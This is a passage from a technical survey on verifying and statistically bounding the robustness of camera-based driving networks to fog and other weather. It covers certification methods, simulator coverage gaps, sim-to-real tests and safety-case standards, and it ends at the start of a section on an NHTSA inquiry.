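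Median smoothing with random pixel noise, the method of Chiang and colleagues, gives the stiffness estimate an interval that holds for every pixel change up to a chosen Euclidean size ε. The controller then picks a speed and steering settings that keep the car stable for any stiffness in that interval. A larger ε widens the interval, so the controller slows the car and, in the extreme case, stops it. The guarantee can therefore hold for any ε.

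In CARLA, deliberate pixel changes raised the instability score of the unprotected version from 0 to 200. With smoothing, the score stayed at 0, and the permitted speed was almost the same as without an attack. The evaluation also included two sets of real road images.

The images show sun, rain and snow, but the certificate covers only pixel changes around each image. In the version of the system that classifies CARLA frames by weather, the certified size of these changes was 0.61 at the lowest noise level. The clear and foggy renders in the earlier smoothing example differed by about 25, roughly forty times as much. Certifying against weather changes would require replacing pixel noise with one of the weather-based forms of smoothing.

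The proof also assumes that the smoothed estimate on the unaltered image lies within a known distance β of the true stiffness. Yang and colleagues had no measured stiffness, so they used the middle of the range listed for each weather or road type. If the listed range is wrong for a particular wet road, the interval can miss the true stiffness, in which case the stability guarantee no longer holds.

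The method suits systems that keep a separate controller. An end-to-end network produces no friction estimate to pass to a controller, so a developer would have to redesign the system to use the method.

### Following every position the car could reach

Reachability analysis bounds the car's movement as well as the network's steering. It starts from a set of positions and headings. At each step, it bounds the steering over every image the camera could record from that set, then moves the set forward using the car's equations of motion. If the set never touches the lane edge, no car starting in the original set leaves the lane within the number of steps covered. This method doesn't need a fitted reaction time, because the calculation includes both the drift and the correction.

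Lane-keeping is hard to verify because no formula gives the camera image from each position of the car. In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a generator g(s, z) that produces the image from the car's state s and ten numbers z, which represent everything else that affects the image, such as light and road texture. For each starting state, the verifier α,β-CROWN accounts for every value of z at every step.

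Covering every starting state as well would take too much computation, so they draw 2,000 at random and find the share from which the verifier proves the car safe for K steps. Subtracting the Hoeffding margin, 0.030 at 95% confidence, gives a lower limit on the probability that a drive from a random starting state is safe for K steps. If the verifier proves a network safe from all 2,000 states, this limit is 97%. The exact limit for a sample with no failures is 99.85%, so they could tighten their best results without any more runs.

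The bounds for ordinary networks are too loose to prove much over many steps. Ma and colleagues therefore train the steering network with a penalty on how fast its reachable set spreads, beginning with short drives and lengthening them. They also train more often on the starting states that are hardest to verify. In all their test settings, including CARLA lane following and a one-tenth-scale car in a model city, this training gave higher guaranteed probabilities than three existing methods for training safe controllers.

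The guarantee assumes that, for every state and every real condition, some z produces an image within a distance ε of the true one. Ma and colleagues checked this by searching for the best z for each image in a test set, and the average error fell as they increased the dimension of z. But the assumption concerns the worst image, and the average error can be low even if the generator fails completely on dense fog, for example. The paper also gives no value for ε, although the proof requires the verifier to allow for it.

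The CARLA experiment is limited in other ways. The images are 8 by 16 greyscale pixels, and the safety limit is 1.0 m from the lane centre. With the lane and car widths from the Michigan study, a car at that limit would be 33 cm over the line. The ten numbers in z are unlabelled, so nobody can say which fog densities the guarantee covers.

### World models as the camera

A world model is a network trained to predict what a system will observe. Two groups have each used one in place of the camera when verifying emergency braking in CARLA, where the state is the distance to an obstacle and the car's speed.

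Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, remove z so that each state gives exactly one image. They argue that a verifier otherwise has to cover a wide range of meaningless z values, most of which produce images no camera would record. On the braking test, the interval for the safety margin was 0.48 wide on average, compared with 1.83 for a generator with z. They also train the world model so that the controller responds to the model's images as it does to the simulator's, the same principle as checking a fog model by the network's steering. They found that too much weight on this goal makes the images poor, because the model then fits one controller instead of the camera.

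With only one image per state, the weather cannot vary, so a developer would have to train a separate model for each fog density and would still have no guarantee for the densities in between. Geng and colleagues warn that their model may struggle with large changes in lighting. The verifier also failed to decide 56% of the braking test's starting conditions within its 800-second limit.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) keeps the variation but ties it to physical quantities such as lighting, each with a declared range. The state sets the geometry of the image, and the physical quantities rescale and shift the model's internal channels. This should suit changes in lighting, but fog fades distant objects more than near ones, so the model can reproduce fog only if different channels happen to represent the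 near and far parts of the scene.

They divided distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells. For colour images, after 550 hours on a graphics processor, the verifier had proved 4,677 cells safe and found crashes in 3,498. It had not yet analysed 1,822 of the remaining 1,825. Most of the crashes are due to braking limits and have little to do with the camera. On the braking figures they give, a car at 30 m/s needs 57 m to stop, and no controller could avoid the obstacle from about 32% of the grid, compared with the 35% where the verifier found crashes.

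The colour result uses a convolutional network to estimate distance because the original network's attention layers are much harder to bound. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their world model to the camera it replaces. Like Ma and colleagues, they allow the unseen conditions to change freely at every step, so in both methods the weather can change unrealistically fast.

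The five methods give guarantees of different kinds:

| Source | Covered in the worst case | Sampled | Assumed about the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghalan and colleagues | Every blend strength at each captured pose | Nothing in the certificate; laps serve as a check | Blends of two renders stand for weather in between |
| Yang and colleagues | Every pixel change up to a set size | Noisy copies of each image | The friction estimate on the unaltered image is close to the truth |
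| Ma and colleagues | Every generator setting, over K steps | 2,000 starting states | Some generated image is close to every real one |
| Geng and colleagues | Every starting state in a certified cell | Simulations that only guide the search | One generated image per state matches the camera |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Every starting state in a verified cell and every declared physical setting | Simulations that only look for crashes | Generated images match the camera's |

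A lane-keeping certificate for fog could combine a world model that has fog density as a named setting, steering in place of braking, and a limit on how quickly the density changes. The obstacle is the amount of computation. Braking needs two state variables, whereas lane keeping needs three (the car's offset, heading and position along the road). At 100 divisions per variable, that raises the number of cells from 10,000 to a million.

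## What the bound is worth when the simulator leaves conditions out

Every bound so far holds only for the images or drives that a simulator, formula or generator produced. The failure rate on real roads can be well above the bound if the simulator cannot produce some conditions, if the tester samples conditions in proportions that don't match the road, or if the simulator renders a condition unlike the real thing. Drawing more samples doesn't correct any of these faults, and each needs a different correction.

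### Conditions the simulator cannot produce

Simulator coverage is the share of real operating conditions that the simulator can produce and the test actually sampled. Let m be the rest, the uncovered share of real driving. If p is an upper limit on the failure rate in the covered conditions, and the tester knows nothing about the others, the network might fail in every one of them. The real failure rate q therefore satisfies

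$$q \;\le\; (1-m)\,p + m.$$

With p = 1% and m = 2%, the limit on q is 0.98 × 1% + 2%, or about 3%, three times the figure from the simulator. A run of 299 clean drives supports p = 1%. Ten times as many clean drives lower p to 0.1% but lower the limit on q only to 2.1%. No number of simulated drives can bring the limit below 2%, because none of them comes from the uncovered conditions.

The simulator can't be used to estimate m either, so an engineer needs a record of real conditions, such as weather data or camera recordings from the roads in question. If the engineer picks 500 recorded drives at random and finds three whose conditions the simulator could not have produced, the exact 95% limit on m is about 1.5%. Since the limit on p can also be wrong 5% of the time, the two together hold with only 90% confidence. Computing each limit at 97.5% restores 95% overall, but it raises the clean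 run needed for p = 1% from 299 drives to 368.

Counting conditions by name makes m too low. Ghalan and colleagues tested "low sun" and "fog", for example, but none of their laps had the sun shining into the lens or the car driving from clear air into a fog bank.

### Conditions in the wrong proportions

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* defines a failure rate for a randomly chosen real scenario. If the real conditions fall into classes, with failure rate θᵢ in class i and a share wᵢ of real driving, the overall rate is

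$$\theta = \sum_i w_i\,\theta_i.$$

A pooled result from a simulator uses the same sum with the test's own shares in place of wᵢ. The roundabout scores of the dropout network that Michelmore and colleagues tested show how much this matters: 0.87 without rain and 0.58 with it. If r is the share of runs in rain and s is the safety score in rain, then

$$0.58 = 0.87\,(1-r) + r\,s.$$

Since s cannot be negative, r must be at least 1 − 0.58/0.87, or about a third. At that minimum, s is zero, which fits the report that the network failed catastrophically in the rain. If s is zero, the score in a place where rain falls on 5% of drives would be 0.95 × 0.87 + 0.05 × 0, or about 0.83.

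Michelmore and colleagues did not publish that last figure, which is a reweighting of their two scores. The guess about r barely changes it. If half the runs had been in rain, s would be 0.29 and the reweighted score 0.84. The mix of dry conditions matters more, because the 0.87 is an equally weighted average of the scores in clear weather (1.00) and dimmer afternoon light (0.74). With 75% clear, 20% afternoon and 5% rain, the score would be 0.90. Even then, the network would fail on one drive in ten, including every drive in the rain.

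More runs in the old proportions would not have revealed any of this. Running 18,445 drives would narrow the margin around the 0.58 to 0.01, but the 0.58 would still be 0.25 below the figure for the place with 5% rain.

Shares can also be wrong within a single condition. A tester who draws fog strengths evenly from 0 to 1 gives dense fog and light mist the same weight. If no strength is more than W times as common on the road as in the test, the real failure rate is at most Wp. Network A, the invented network that fails in a narrow band holding 0.8% of evenly drawn strengths, would fail at most 2.4% of the time on a road where W is 3. For a modest W, a small p still gives a small limit, but W is infinite and the limit is useless if the road has any strength that the test never draws.

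Sampling conditions in proportions that differ from real driving can be a good idea when the aim is to find faults. Suppose fog makes up 1% of real driving, the network fails on 10% of foggy drives, and the tester can run 300 drives. In real proportions, about three of the drives are foggy and the chance of seeing a failure in fog is 26%. Splitting the drives equally among five conditions puts 60 in fog and raises the chance to 99.8%.

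Testing in real proportions works better when the fault occurs in common conditions. If clear weather makes up 90% of driving and the network fails on 1% of clear drives, testing in real proportions finds the fault 93% of the time, while an equal split across conditions finds it only 45% of the time. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* also concludes algebraically that neither kind of testing is always better. A tester can use an equal split to find faults, provided the final estimate weights each condition's failure rate by its real share of driving.

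### Conditions rendered unlike reality

Suppose now that the simulator includes every condition in the right proportion but draws some of them badly. One way to allow for this uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. "The car leaves its lane" is an event, so if the simulated and real distributions of drives are a distance d apart,

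$$q \;\le\; p + d.$$

With p = 0.1% and d = 0.03, the simulated bound of 0.1% becomes a limit of 3.1% on q. Running 29,956 clean drives would lower p to 0.01%, but the limit on q would still be 3.01%.

This inequality covers all three faults, since any difference between the distributions adds to d, but it works poorly when only the proportions are wrong. An equal mix of clear, afternoon and rain is at a distance of 0.42 from the 75/20/5 mix above, which makes the bound useless, while reweighting corrects the difference exactly.

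The harder problem is finding d. If someone mixes simulated and real images in equal numbers, the best possible guesser labels a share (1 + d)/2 of them correctly, which is only 51.5% when d is 0.03. People can easily tell a CARLA frame from a photograph, so d is close to 1 for whole images and the inequality gives no information. A value like 0.03 is believable only when d is measured over a few quantities, such as fog density and the height of the sun. The engineer then has to show separately that the network steers the same way in rendered fog as in real fog of the same density.

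An engineer can compare how often the network fails, how it behaves in each state, or how well a simulator predicts real outcomes, instead of comparing images.

### Comparing failure rates on the road and in simulation

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* proposes a test that it calls risk estimation fidelity. The tester estimates the failure rate on a small number of road scenarios and on a larger number of comparable simulated ones. The simulator passes if the two estimates differ by less than ε with a probability above 1 − α. The difference between them has three parts:

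$$\hat\theta^s - \hat\theta^r = (\hat\theta^s - \theta^s) + (\theta^s - \theta^r) + (\theta^r - \hat\theta^r).$$

Here θˢ and θʳ are the true rates in the simulator and on the road, and the hats mark estimates. The outer terms are sampling errors, which shrink as the tester collects more data. The middle term is the simulator's bias, which only a better simulator can reduce.

The paper illustrates the test with the invented near-miss rate mentioned earlier, 2.25% (45 of 2,000 simulated scenarios), and a road rate of 3.4% (17 of 500). The rates differ by 1.15 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.88 points. For ε = 2 points, the probability is 0.83, below the required 0.95, so the simulator fails. It would pass only if ε were at least about 2.6 points.

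Doubling the simulated runs in the example to 4,000 gives 102 near misses, or 2.55%, and raises the probability to 0.91. Most of that gain comes from the new rate, which happens to be closer to the road figure. If the simulated rate had stayed at 2.25%, doubling the runs would have raised the probability only to 0.84, and unlimited runs only to 0.85. The simulator passes only after the engineers improve it and 58 of 2,000 new runs end in a near miss, which raises the probability to 0.951, barely enough.

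After passing, the simulator runs 50,000 scenarios and gives a narrow interval of 2.69% to 2.98% for its own output. Widening this by the permitted 2 points on each side gives roughly 0.7% to 5.0% for the road. The 500 road scenarios alone, under the same normal approximation, give 1.8% to 5.0%, so the 50,000 simulated scenarios have not lowered the upper limit. The simulator would have to pass with a much smaller ε to be useful. That takes more road data, since the 500 road scenarios contribute most of the standard error.

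Two failure rates can also match while the failures themselves differ. A network might fail as often in simulated darkness as in real fog, and the simulator would pass. This limitation appears in the paper, along with a warning about rare failures. If the real failure rate is 0.1%, a sample of 500 road scenarios contains no failures 61% of the time, and a simulator in which the car never fails would then match the sampled rate exactly.

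Pairing real and simulated trials gives more information than comparing their totals. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) describes SureSim, another group's method, which runs the same trials in reality and in simulation, measures the average difference, and uses it to correct a much larger set of simulated trials. As an invented example, suppose an engineer pairs 100 drives in fog. The car fails on eight of the real drives, and in simulation it fails on five of those eight and no others. A further 10,000 simulated drives have a failure rate of 5.5%. The corrected estimate is 5.5% + (8% − 5%) = 8.5%. Its standard error is about 1.7 points, compared with 2.7 points for the 100 real drives alone, because the simulated outcome matches the real one in 97 of the 100 pairs.

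Weather makes it hard to pair real drives with simulated ones. Chen and Weng's example is a robot moving the same red box from the same starting position, which anyone can copy in a simulator. An engineer cannot create 50 m fog on a given bend, so they would have to measure the fog and the car's starting position on each real drive and reproduce both in the simulator. If the measured fog density is wrong, the simulated drive does not match the real one, and the correction becomes noisier.

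Chen and Weng also describe an older approach that assumes a limit on the gap and adds that limit to the simulated bound. The inequality q ≤ p + d works the same way. The result is valid only if the assumed limit is at least as large as the actual gap, and choosing a larger limit to be cautious loosens the bound by the same amount.

### Comparing behaviour state by state

A single failure rate cannot show where the simulator and the road differ. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, build a model with separate measurements for each state of the system, then check those measurements in a new environment. The method has three steps:

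1. Divide the possible states, such as positions and speeds, into cells. In each cell, record how often the vision network returns each estimate of the state, and put an exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval around each frequency.
2. Combine these intervals with the known controller and equations of motion. A program called a model checker finds the lowest probability of success that any frequencies inside the intervals allow.
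3. Collect data in the new environment. In each cell, compute the probability that the true frequencies there lie inside the old intervals, and take the median over all cells as the confidence that the model still applies.

A developer who built such a model in clear weather could use the third step to check whether it still holds in fog before relying on the guarantee. If it doesn't, the guarantee no longer applies.

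The main test simulated an agent that steers toward a waypoint on a 12-by-12 map using noisy estimates of the waypoint's position. The model checker guaranteed a success rate of at least 58%. In four data sets from the original environment, the agent always succeeded, and the median confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78. In each of ten environments where the estimates had a constant offset, the confidence was 0.00.

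That separation is less impressive than it looks, because every offset was at least 2.45 units and the agent had to get within 2.0 units of the waypoint. An agent that heads for a point 2.45 units from the target will often miss, and the success rates were 51% at best. Peper and colleagues left out smaller offsets because they could not be certain whether those environments fell inside the model. Moderate fog, which makes a network a little worse, resembles the cases they excluded.

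The median is also a weak summary for a safety claim, since nearly half the cells can fail without affecting it. If bends made up 40% of the cells and the network behaved differently on all of them in fog, the median might still be high. Peper and colleagues prove their formal guarantee for their most conservative version, which uses the worst cell. They prefer the median in practice because some cells contain too few data points to give a useful answer.

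Cell size also changes the result. In a separate comparison with the same agent, shrinking the cells from 1.0 to 0.5 units raised the guaranteed success rate from 0.036 to 0.9998. Peper and colleagues also tested a standard problem in which a car has to gather speed to climb a hill, with a vision network estimating its position from noisy pictures. The two guarantees they report, both 0.9991, are for a car already close to the goal and at or near its top speed. They give shifted-environment results only for the waypoint task.

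For lane keeping, the cells would have to cover the car's offset, heading and position along the road, and every cell would need real data. Peper and colleagues list the size of the models and the amount of data needed as limits of their method.

Simulation-gap functions also work state by state, but they compare a different pair. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, bound the difference between a simple mathematical model of a machine and a detailed simulator of it. If f(x, u) is the next state that the model predicts from state x and control input u, and f̂(x, u, w) is the simulator's next state with random disturbance w, the gap function γ satisfies

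$$\big|\,E_w\,\hat f(x,u,w) - f(x,u)\,\big| \;\le\; \gamma(x,u).$$

The method runs the simulator 1,000 times at each of many sampled states, compares its average output with the model's, and fits a function that lies above all the differences. A Lipschitz constant extends this bound to the states in between, as it did for the grid of fog strengths, and Chebyshev's inequality accounts for the error in the averages. The controller then treats the gap between simulator and model as a disturbance it must withstand.

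A controller from earlier work was tested on a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. It did not account for randomness in the simulator, and it hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 runs. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same starting point. The formal guarantee is weaker than that result, because it holds with about 96% confidence and covers only the average path, which can miss an obstacle that many individual runs hit. The bound is also loose. For each position coordinate, it is about 0.112 units per step, eleven times as far as the model robot can move in one 0.01-second step.

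Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the simulator is close to reality and leave measuring the gap with real data to future work, so their bound doesn't address unrealistic fog. The bound could help with the lane-keeping calculation, which uses the bicycle model and so assumes that the wheels never slide sideways. A gap function between that model and CARLA's simulated car would give a margin to subtract from the room the car has in the lane.

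### Letting real trials decide

Chen and Weng's own method uses simulators without trusting them, and it needs no paired trials. It tests every candidate value μ of the real failure rate by betting against it. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and sets a stake λ before each real drive. Let y be 1 if the car fails and 0 if it doesn't. The drive then multiplies the wealth by

$$1 + \lambda\,(y - \mu).$$

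If μ is the true rate, the wealth doesn't grow on average, whatever stakes the bettor chooses. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%. The tester rules out every candidate against which the wealth has reached 20, and the remaining candidates give a 95% interval for the real failure rate. The tester can check the interval after every drive and stop at any time.

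The simulators are used only to set the stakes. Each one predicts an average and a variance, and the method gives more weight to simulators whose predictions fit the real outcomes so far. With weighted average m and weighted variance v, the stake is proportional to (m − μ)/(v + (m − μ)²), clipped so that a single loss cannot wipe out the wealth.

If the candidate is μ = 10% and the simulators predict a failure rate of 1%, the formula gives a large negative stake, which clipping might limit to −1. Each clean real drive then multiplies the wealth by 1.1, so 32 clean drives in a row rule the candidate out. One failure multiplies the wealth by 0.1, and recovering from it takes another 25 clean drives. If the simulators wrongly predict 30%, the stake is +0.8 and each clean drive multiplies the wealth by 0.92. The tester can't rule out 10% until the stakes change, so the interval stays wide. It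 is still valid, which Chen and Weng prove for any set of simulators, however bad.

However, even a good simulator cannot replace real drives when failures are rare. The stake cannot go below −1/(1 − μ), so a clean drive multiplies the wealth by at most 1/(1 − μ). Ruling out μ = 1% therefore takes at least 299 clean real drives, the same number that the clean-sample formula requires without a simulator. Ruling out μ = 0.1% takes at least 2,995.

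The reported gains are for measurements that vary more from trial to trial. Across made-up distributions and tests on three robots, the intervals were 51.6% narrower on average than those of nine other methods, and about 32% narrower with at most 30 trials. The robots were a humanoid following speed commands, a wheeled robot with an arm that had to find a target, and a four-legged robot recovering from a push. For the last two, Chen and Weng had no simulator of the robot and used hundreds of generic probability distributions instead. Most of the benefit in those two tests came from placing sensible bets, so they give little evidence of the value of a realistic simulator.

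The proof also requires the real trials to be independent and to come from the real mix of conditions. If a team does all its road tests in July, the interval applies only to July conditions.

None of these tests involved an end-to-end driving network, and only the fidelity test was written with cars in mind:

| Method | Needed from the real world | Tried on |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity test | A random sample of road scenarios with some failures in it | Invented near-miss counts for self-driving cars |
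| SureSim | Real trials, each with a simulated twin | A humanoid robot, in Chen and Weng's comparison |
| Peper and colleagues | Data from the new environment in every cell | A simulated waypoint task |
| Sangeerth and colleagues | Nothing, if the simulator is accurate | A simulated TurtleBot and a simulated pendulum |
| Chen and Weng | Independent trials in the real mix of conditions | Humanoid, wheeled and four-legged robots |

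### Reporting coverage condition by condition

Testers often report coverage as the percentage of listed scenarios they ran. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* points out that this percentage does not translate into a failure rate. A tester who drives each of 50 weather combinations once without a failure has covered the whole list, but each clean drive shows only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate in that combination is below 95%.

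A more useful report has one row for each condition, with its share of real driving, the test result, and a column for what the simulator left out. Here is an example for an invented network:

| Condition | Share of real driving | Drives | Failures | Upper limit | Not simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 70% | 459 | 0 | 1.0% | Sudden changes of light, as at a tunnel exit |
| Dry night | 15% | 459 | 5 | 2.8% | Oncoming headlights |
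| Rain | 8% | 459 | 9 | 4.0% | Drops on the lens |
| Fog | 3% | 459 | 20 | 7.1% | Banks that begin partway along the road |
| Low sun | 2% | 459 | 0 | 1.0% | Sun shining into the lens |
| Snow | 2% | 0 | – | 100% | Everything |

Each limit has a 1% chance of being wrong, so all five hold at once with 95% confidence. Multiplying each limit by its share and adding the results gives a limit of 3.7% on the real failure rate, and snow accounts for 2 percentage points of that. With unlimited drives and the same observed failure rates, the total would still be about 2.5%.

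The last column matters even for conditions the tester simulated. If the sun shines into the lens on half of low-sun drives, 1% of real driving moves from the low-sun row to a row with a limit of 100%, and the total rises to 4.7%. An engineer who cannot estimate such a share should at least list the gap, so that nobody reads the 1.0% as a limit for every kind of low sun.

The table also separates the simulator's results from the local weather. Without running new simulations, an operator in a town with snow on 10% of drives can change the shares and find that the limit exceeds 10%. The shares change with the seasons, new roads and roadworks, so the operator has to update them.

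The limits in the table still assume that the simulator renders each condition well enough. A developer with some road data can add columns for the number of real drives in each condition and the number of failures among them. In this example, 30 real drives in fog without a failure would support a limit of 9.5%, which is weaker than the simulated 7.1% but doesn't depend on the simulator.

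## Judging whether a bound supports use on real roads

A reviewer deciding whether to accept a short robustness claim, such as "99% robust to fog at 95% confidence", should check whether the tested network resembles the one in the car before considering the percentage.

### The networks with bounds and the networks in cars

The driving networks that Ghalan and colleagues certified use one camera and control only the steering, so they cannot slow the car for a pedestrian or a queue of traffic.

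Newer planners use several cameras. *RoCA* (Yasarla, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical design. An encoder turns the images into tokens, which are lists of numbers that represent the car and the vehicles around it. A planner then uses the tokens to predict a path for each vehicle. RoCA's planner first picks one of several fixed groups of paths, then adds a correction.

That choice makes the planner harder to bound, because the planner can switch groups between two almost identical fog strengths even if the correction changes gradually as fog thickens. No Lipschitz constant covers such a jump, so testing a grid of fog strengths can't give a worst-case bound without a proof that the choice never switches.

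Some proposed models also reason in language. Alpamayo R1 has 10 billion parameters and outputs 64 waypoints covering the next 6.4 seconds, with a sentence explaining the decision. It is far too large for verifiers, but sampling still works. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) report in *Lost in Fog* that each run takes 8 to 15 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor, so 299 samples for one image would take 40 to 75 minutes. That is also too slow for driving a car, so a developer would have to compress the model and test the compressed version separately.

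### Fog tests on current models

Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who work at NVIDIA, ran Alpamayo R1 on 1,996 clips of real driving under eight disturbances: four levels of pixel noise, two brightness changes and two densities of artificial fog. They altered all cameras together. They then compared the predicted path with the path the car had really taken, and with the model's own prediction on the clean clip. The second comparison is the output change. Selected results:

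| Disturbance | Average error against the real path | Path changed by more than "5 m" | Explanation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 m | – | – |
| Mildest noise | 2.01 m | 18.8% | 18.1% |
| Light fog | 2.06 m | 18.1% | 16.9% |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 m | 47.3% | 33.8% |
| Brightness cut to 40% | 2.06 m | 51.7% | 39.0% |
| Strongest noise | 2.30 m | 70.6% | 52.7% |

Heavy fog adds 9 cm to the average error but moves nearly half of the paths past the 5 m threshold. That threshold is smaller than it sounds, because the formula adds up the squared differences at all 64 waypoints and takes the square root, so a total of 5 m is about 5/√64 = 0.63 m at a typical waypoint. The reported averages confirm that the deviation is a total rather than an average over waypoints. Its mean is 10.2 m, but two paths that are each about 2 m from the real one can't be more than about 4 m apart on average.

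Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe 5 m as enough to cross several lanes at highway speed, but it is less than the width of two 3.5 m lanes. A 0.63 m sideways shift would still use up almost all the room a car has on one side in a lane that wide. But the measure also counts differences along the road, such as braking a little earlier, so it doesn't show how many paths left the lane.

Part of the change may not come from fog. The mildest noise barely affects the error, but it moves slightly more paths past the threshold than light fog does. The model picks its output partly at random, and a tiny change in the image may alter the pick even with a fixed seed. Rerunning the clean clips with a different seed would show how much of the 18% is ordinary variation.

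The fog settings are also hard to interpret. They pair a scattering coefficient of 0.3 with about 500 m visibility and 0.7 with about 100 m. Under Koschmieder's law, visibility is inversely proportional to β, so a fivefold drop in visibility needs a fivefold rise in β. This coefficient rises only 2.3 times, so it can't be β.

In *RoboDriveVLM*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested seven planners on 5,689 frames from 250 recorded scenes. They added artificial darkness, brightness, snow, fog, rain and motion blur at three severities. In fog, the average path error of UniAD, a multi-camera planner that doesn't use language, rose from 0.66 m to 0.81 m, and its collision rate rose from 0.13% to 0.56%. For VAD, a similar planner, path error rose from 0.72 m to 0.75 m and collision rate from 0.22% to 0.30%. For DriveVLM, which reasons in language, path error rose from 0.69 m to 0.81 m and collision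 rate from 0.29% to 0.44%.

If the collision rate is measured per frame, UniAD's 0.13% is about seven frames, too few for a precise ratio. Liao and colleagues report that collisions under "extreme weather" reached 907% of the clean rate, but that figure comes from the motion-blur test. In fog, the camera-only version of the planner they built had an error of 0.62 m, while the version with lidar and radar had an error of 0.41 m. A bound on a camera-only network is therefore weak evidence about a car that combines sensors.

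Both studies replayed recorded clips, so no prediction ever moved the car.

### Thirty-two perturbations at two levels

Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, collected 38 kinds of image change from the literature, kept 32 that left the scene recognisable, and applied each at five intensities. In the component test, the SegFormer network labelled every pixel of a road scene, and they scored how well its labels overlapped with the true ones on a scale from 0 to 1. In the system test, a version of DAVE-2 controlled the steering and throttle on ten roads in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car.

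| Perturbation | SegFormer overlap (0.66 unaltered) | Drives completed, Udacity | Drives completed, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Brightness | 0.66 | 92% | 96% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Scattered bright and dark pixels | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |

The noise that hurt SegFormer most hardly affected the driving, while snow had little effect on SegFormer but a large effect on the driving in Udacity. The two tests used different networks for different tasks, so they don't cleanly compare a component with a full system. The gap between the simulators is more useful to a reviewer. Each driving figure comes from 50 drives, which gives a Hoeffding margin of 19 percentage points at 95% confidence. The difference between 30% and 96% in snow is far larger than that, so a claim of robustness to snow has to name the simulator.

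The team set the highest intensity by eye, just below the point where they could no longer understand the picture, so "fog level 5" doesn't convert to a visibility in metres.

They also trained DAVE-2 further on the altered images and drove it in Udacity's own weather on new roads. The share of drives it completed rose from 14% to 57% in fog and from 42% to 78% in rain. The largest reported gain was in darkness, from 5% to 85%, but the 5% looks like a misprint for 50%. The table lists seven failures before the extra training, and every other percentage in it fits a total of 14 roads. Anyone reviewing a claim should recompute the percentages from the counts, which takes a few minutes.

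### A 1% bound and the road death rate

Ghalan and colleagues cite an estimate of one fatal accident per 662 million km for an interstate. Demonstrating a lower rate at 5% significance would take about 6.62 billion test kilometres, over which a car with the existing rate would have ten fatal accidents on average. By the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, such a car would have four or fewer 2.9% of the time and five or fewer 6.7% of the time. The test car can therefore have at most four. A car with half the existing rate would meet that limit only 44% of the time.

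Automotive Fleet quotes Nidhi Kalra of the research organisation RAND, who concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety". It lists alternatives including simulators and mathematical modelling, and bounds belong among these. However, a bound of 1% is very far from the road figure.

At 100 km/h, a car needs 6.62 million hours to cover 662 million km. A network that produces five outputs a second produces about 119 billion in that time. A bound of 1% per image allows 1.2 billion of them to exceed the tolerance. For the car to match the existing death rate, no more than one of those 1.2 billion could lead to a fatal accident.

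A bound per manoeuvre is better, but still not good enough. With one manoeuvre per kilometre, a 1% failure rate means 6.6 million failures for every fatal accident in the benchmark, or about 200,000 if the claim concerns only fog and fog covers 3% of the distance. The real gap is smaller because most failures don't kill anyone, but a steering bound doesn't give the share that do.

More simulation could in principle lower the 1%. Showing a failure rate below one in 662 million takes about 2 billion simulated manoeuvres without a failure. At ten seconds each in real time, these would take 630 years on one computer or seven and a half months on a thousand, which a large company could afford. But the result would show this rate for real roads only if fewer than about 1.5 in a billion real manoeuvres fell outside what the simulator covers, because the uncovered share adds directly to the limit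 on the failure rate.

### Where the evidence fits in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Ghalan and colleagues summarise several standards relevant to safety cases. ISO 26262 covers components whose failure modes engineers can list. ISO 21448 covers hazards that remain when nothing has malfunctioned. ISO/PAS 8800 extends the argument to AI components, and UL 4600 extends it to whole autonomous products. They argue that all of these standards are difficult to apply because the end-to-end networks that drive best are the hardest to describe as a list of failure modes.

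ISO 21448 covers hazards such as a network steering badly in fog while every part works as designed. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe the failure that an analysis under this standard should reveal, in which a system behaves well in normal conditions but degrades silently once its inputs drift outside the operational design domain.

Suppose the safety case claims that the car won't injure anyone because of fog. That claim depends on at least two others, that the car keeps its lane in any fog it is allowed to drive in, and that it notices denser fog and stops driving in time. A bound on steering supports the first. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the bound would be evidence about one trained network. Under UL 4600, it would be a small part of an argument that also has to cover the brakes, the other sensors and whoever takes over driving. Ghalan and colleagues say that "certified", as they use it, doesn't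 mean a vehicle is approved for road use, and that such evidence cannot replace a safety case.

### Regulators' inquiries into poor visibility

The main US inquiry concerns the second claim, about noticing the fog. On 17 October 2024 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-based driver-assistance system. It acted on four reports of crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one crash, the car killed a pedestrian.

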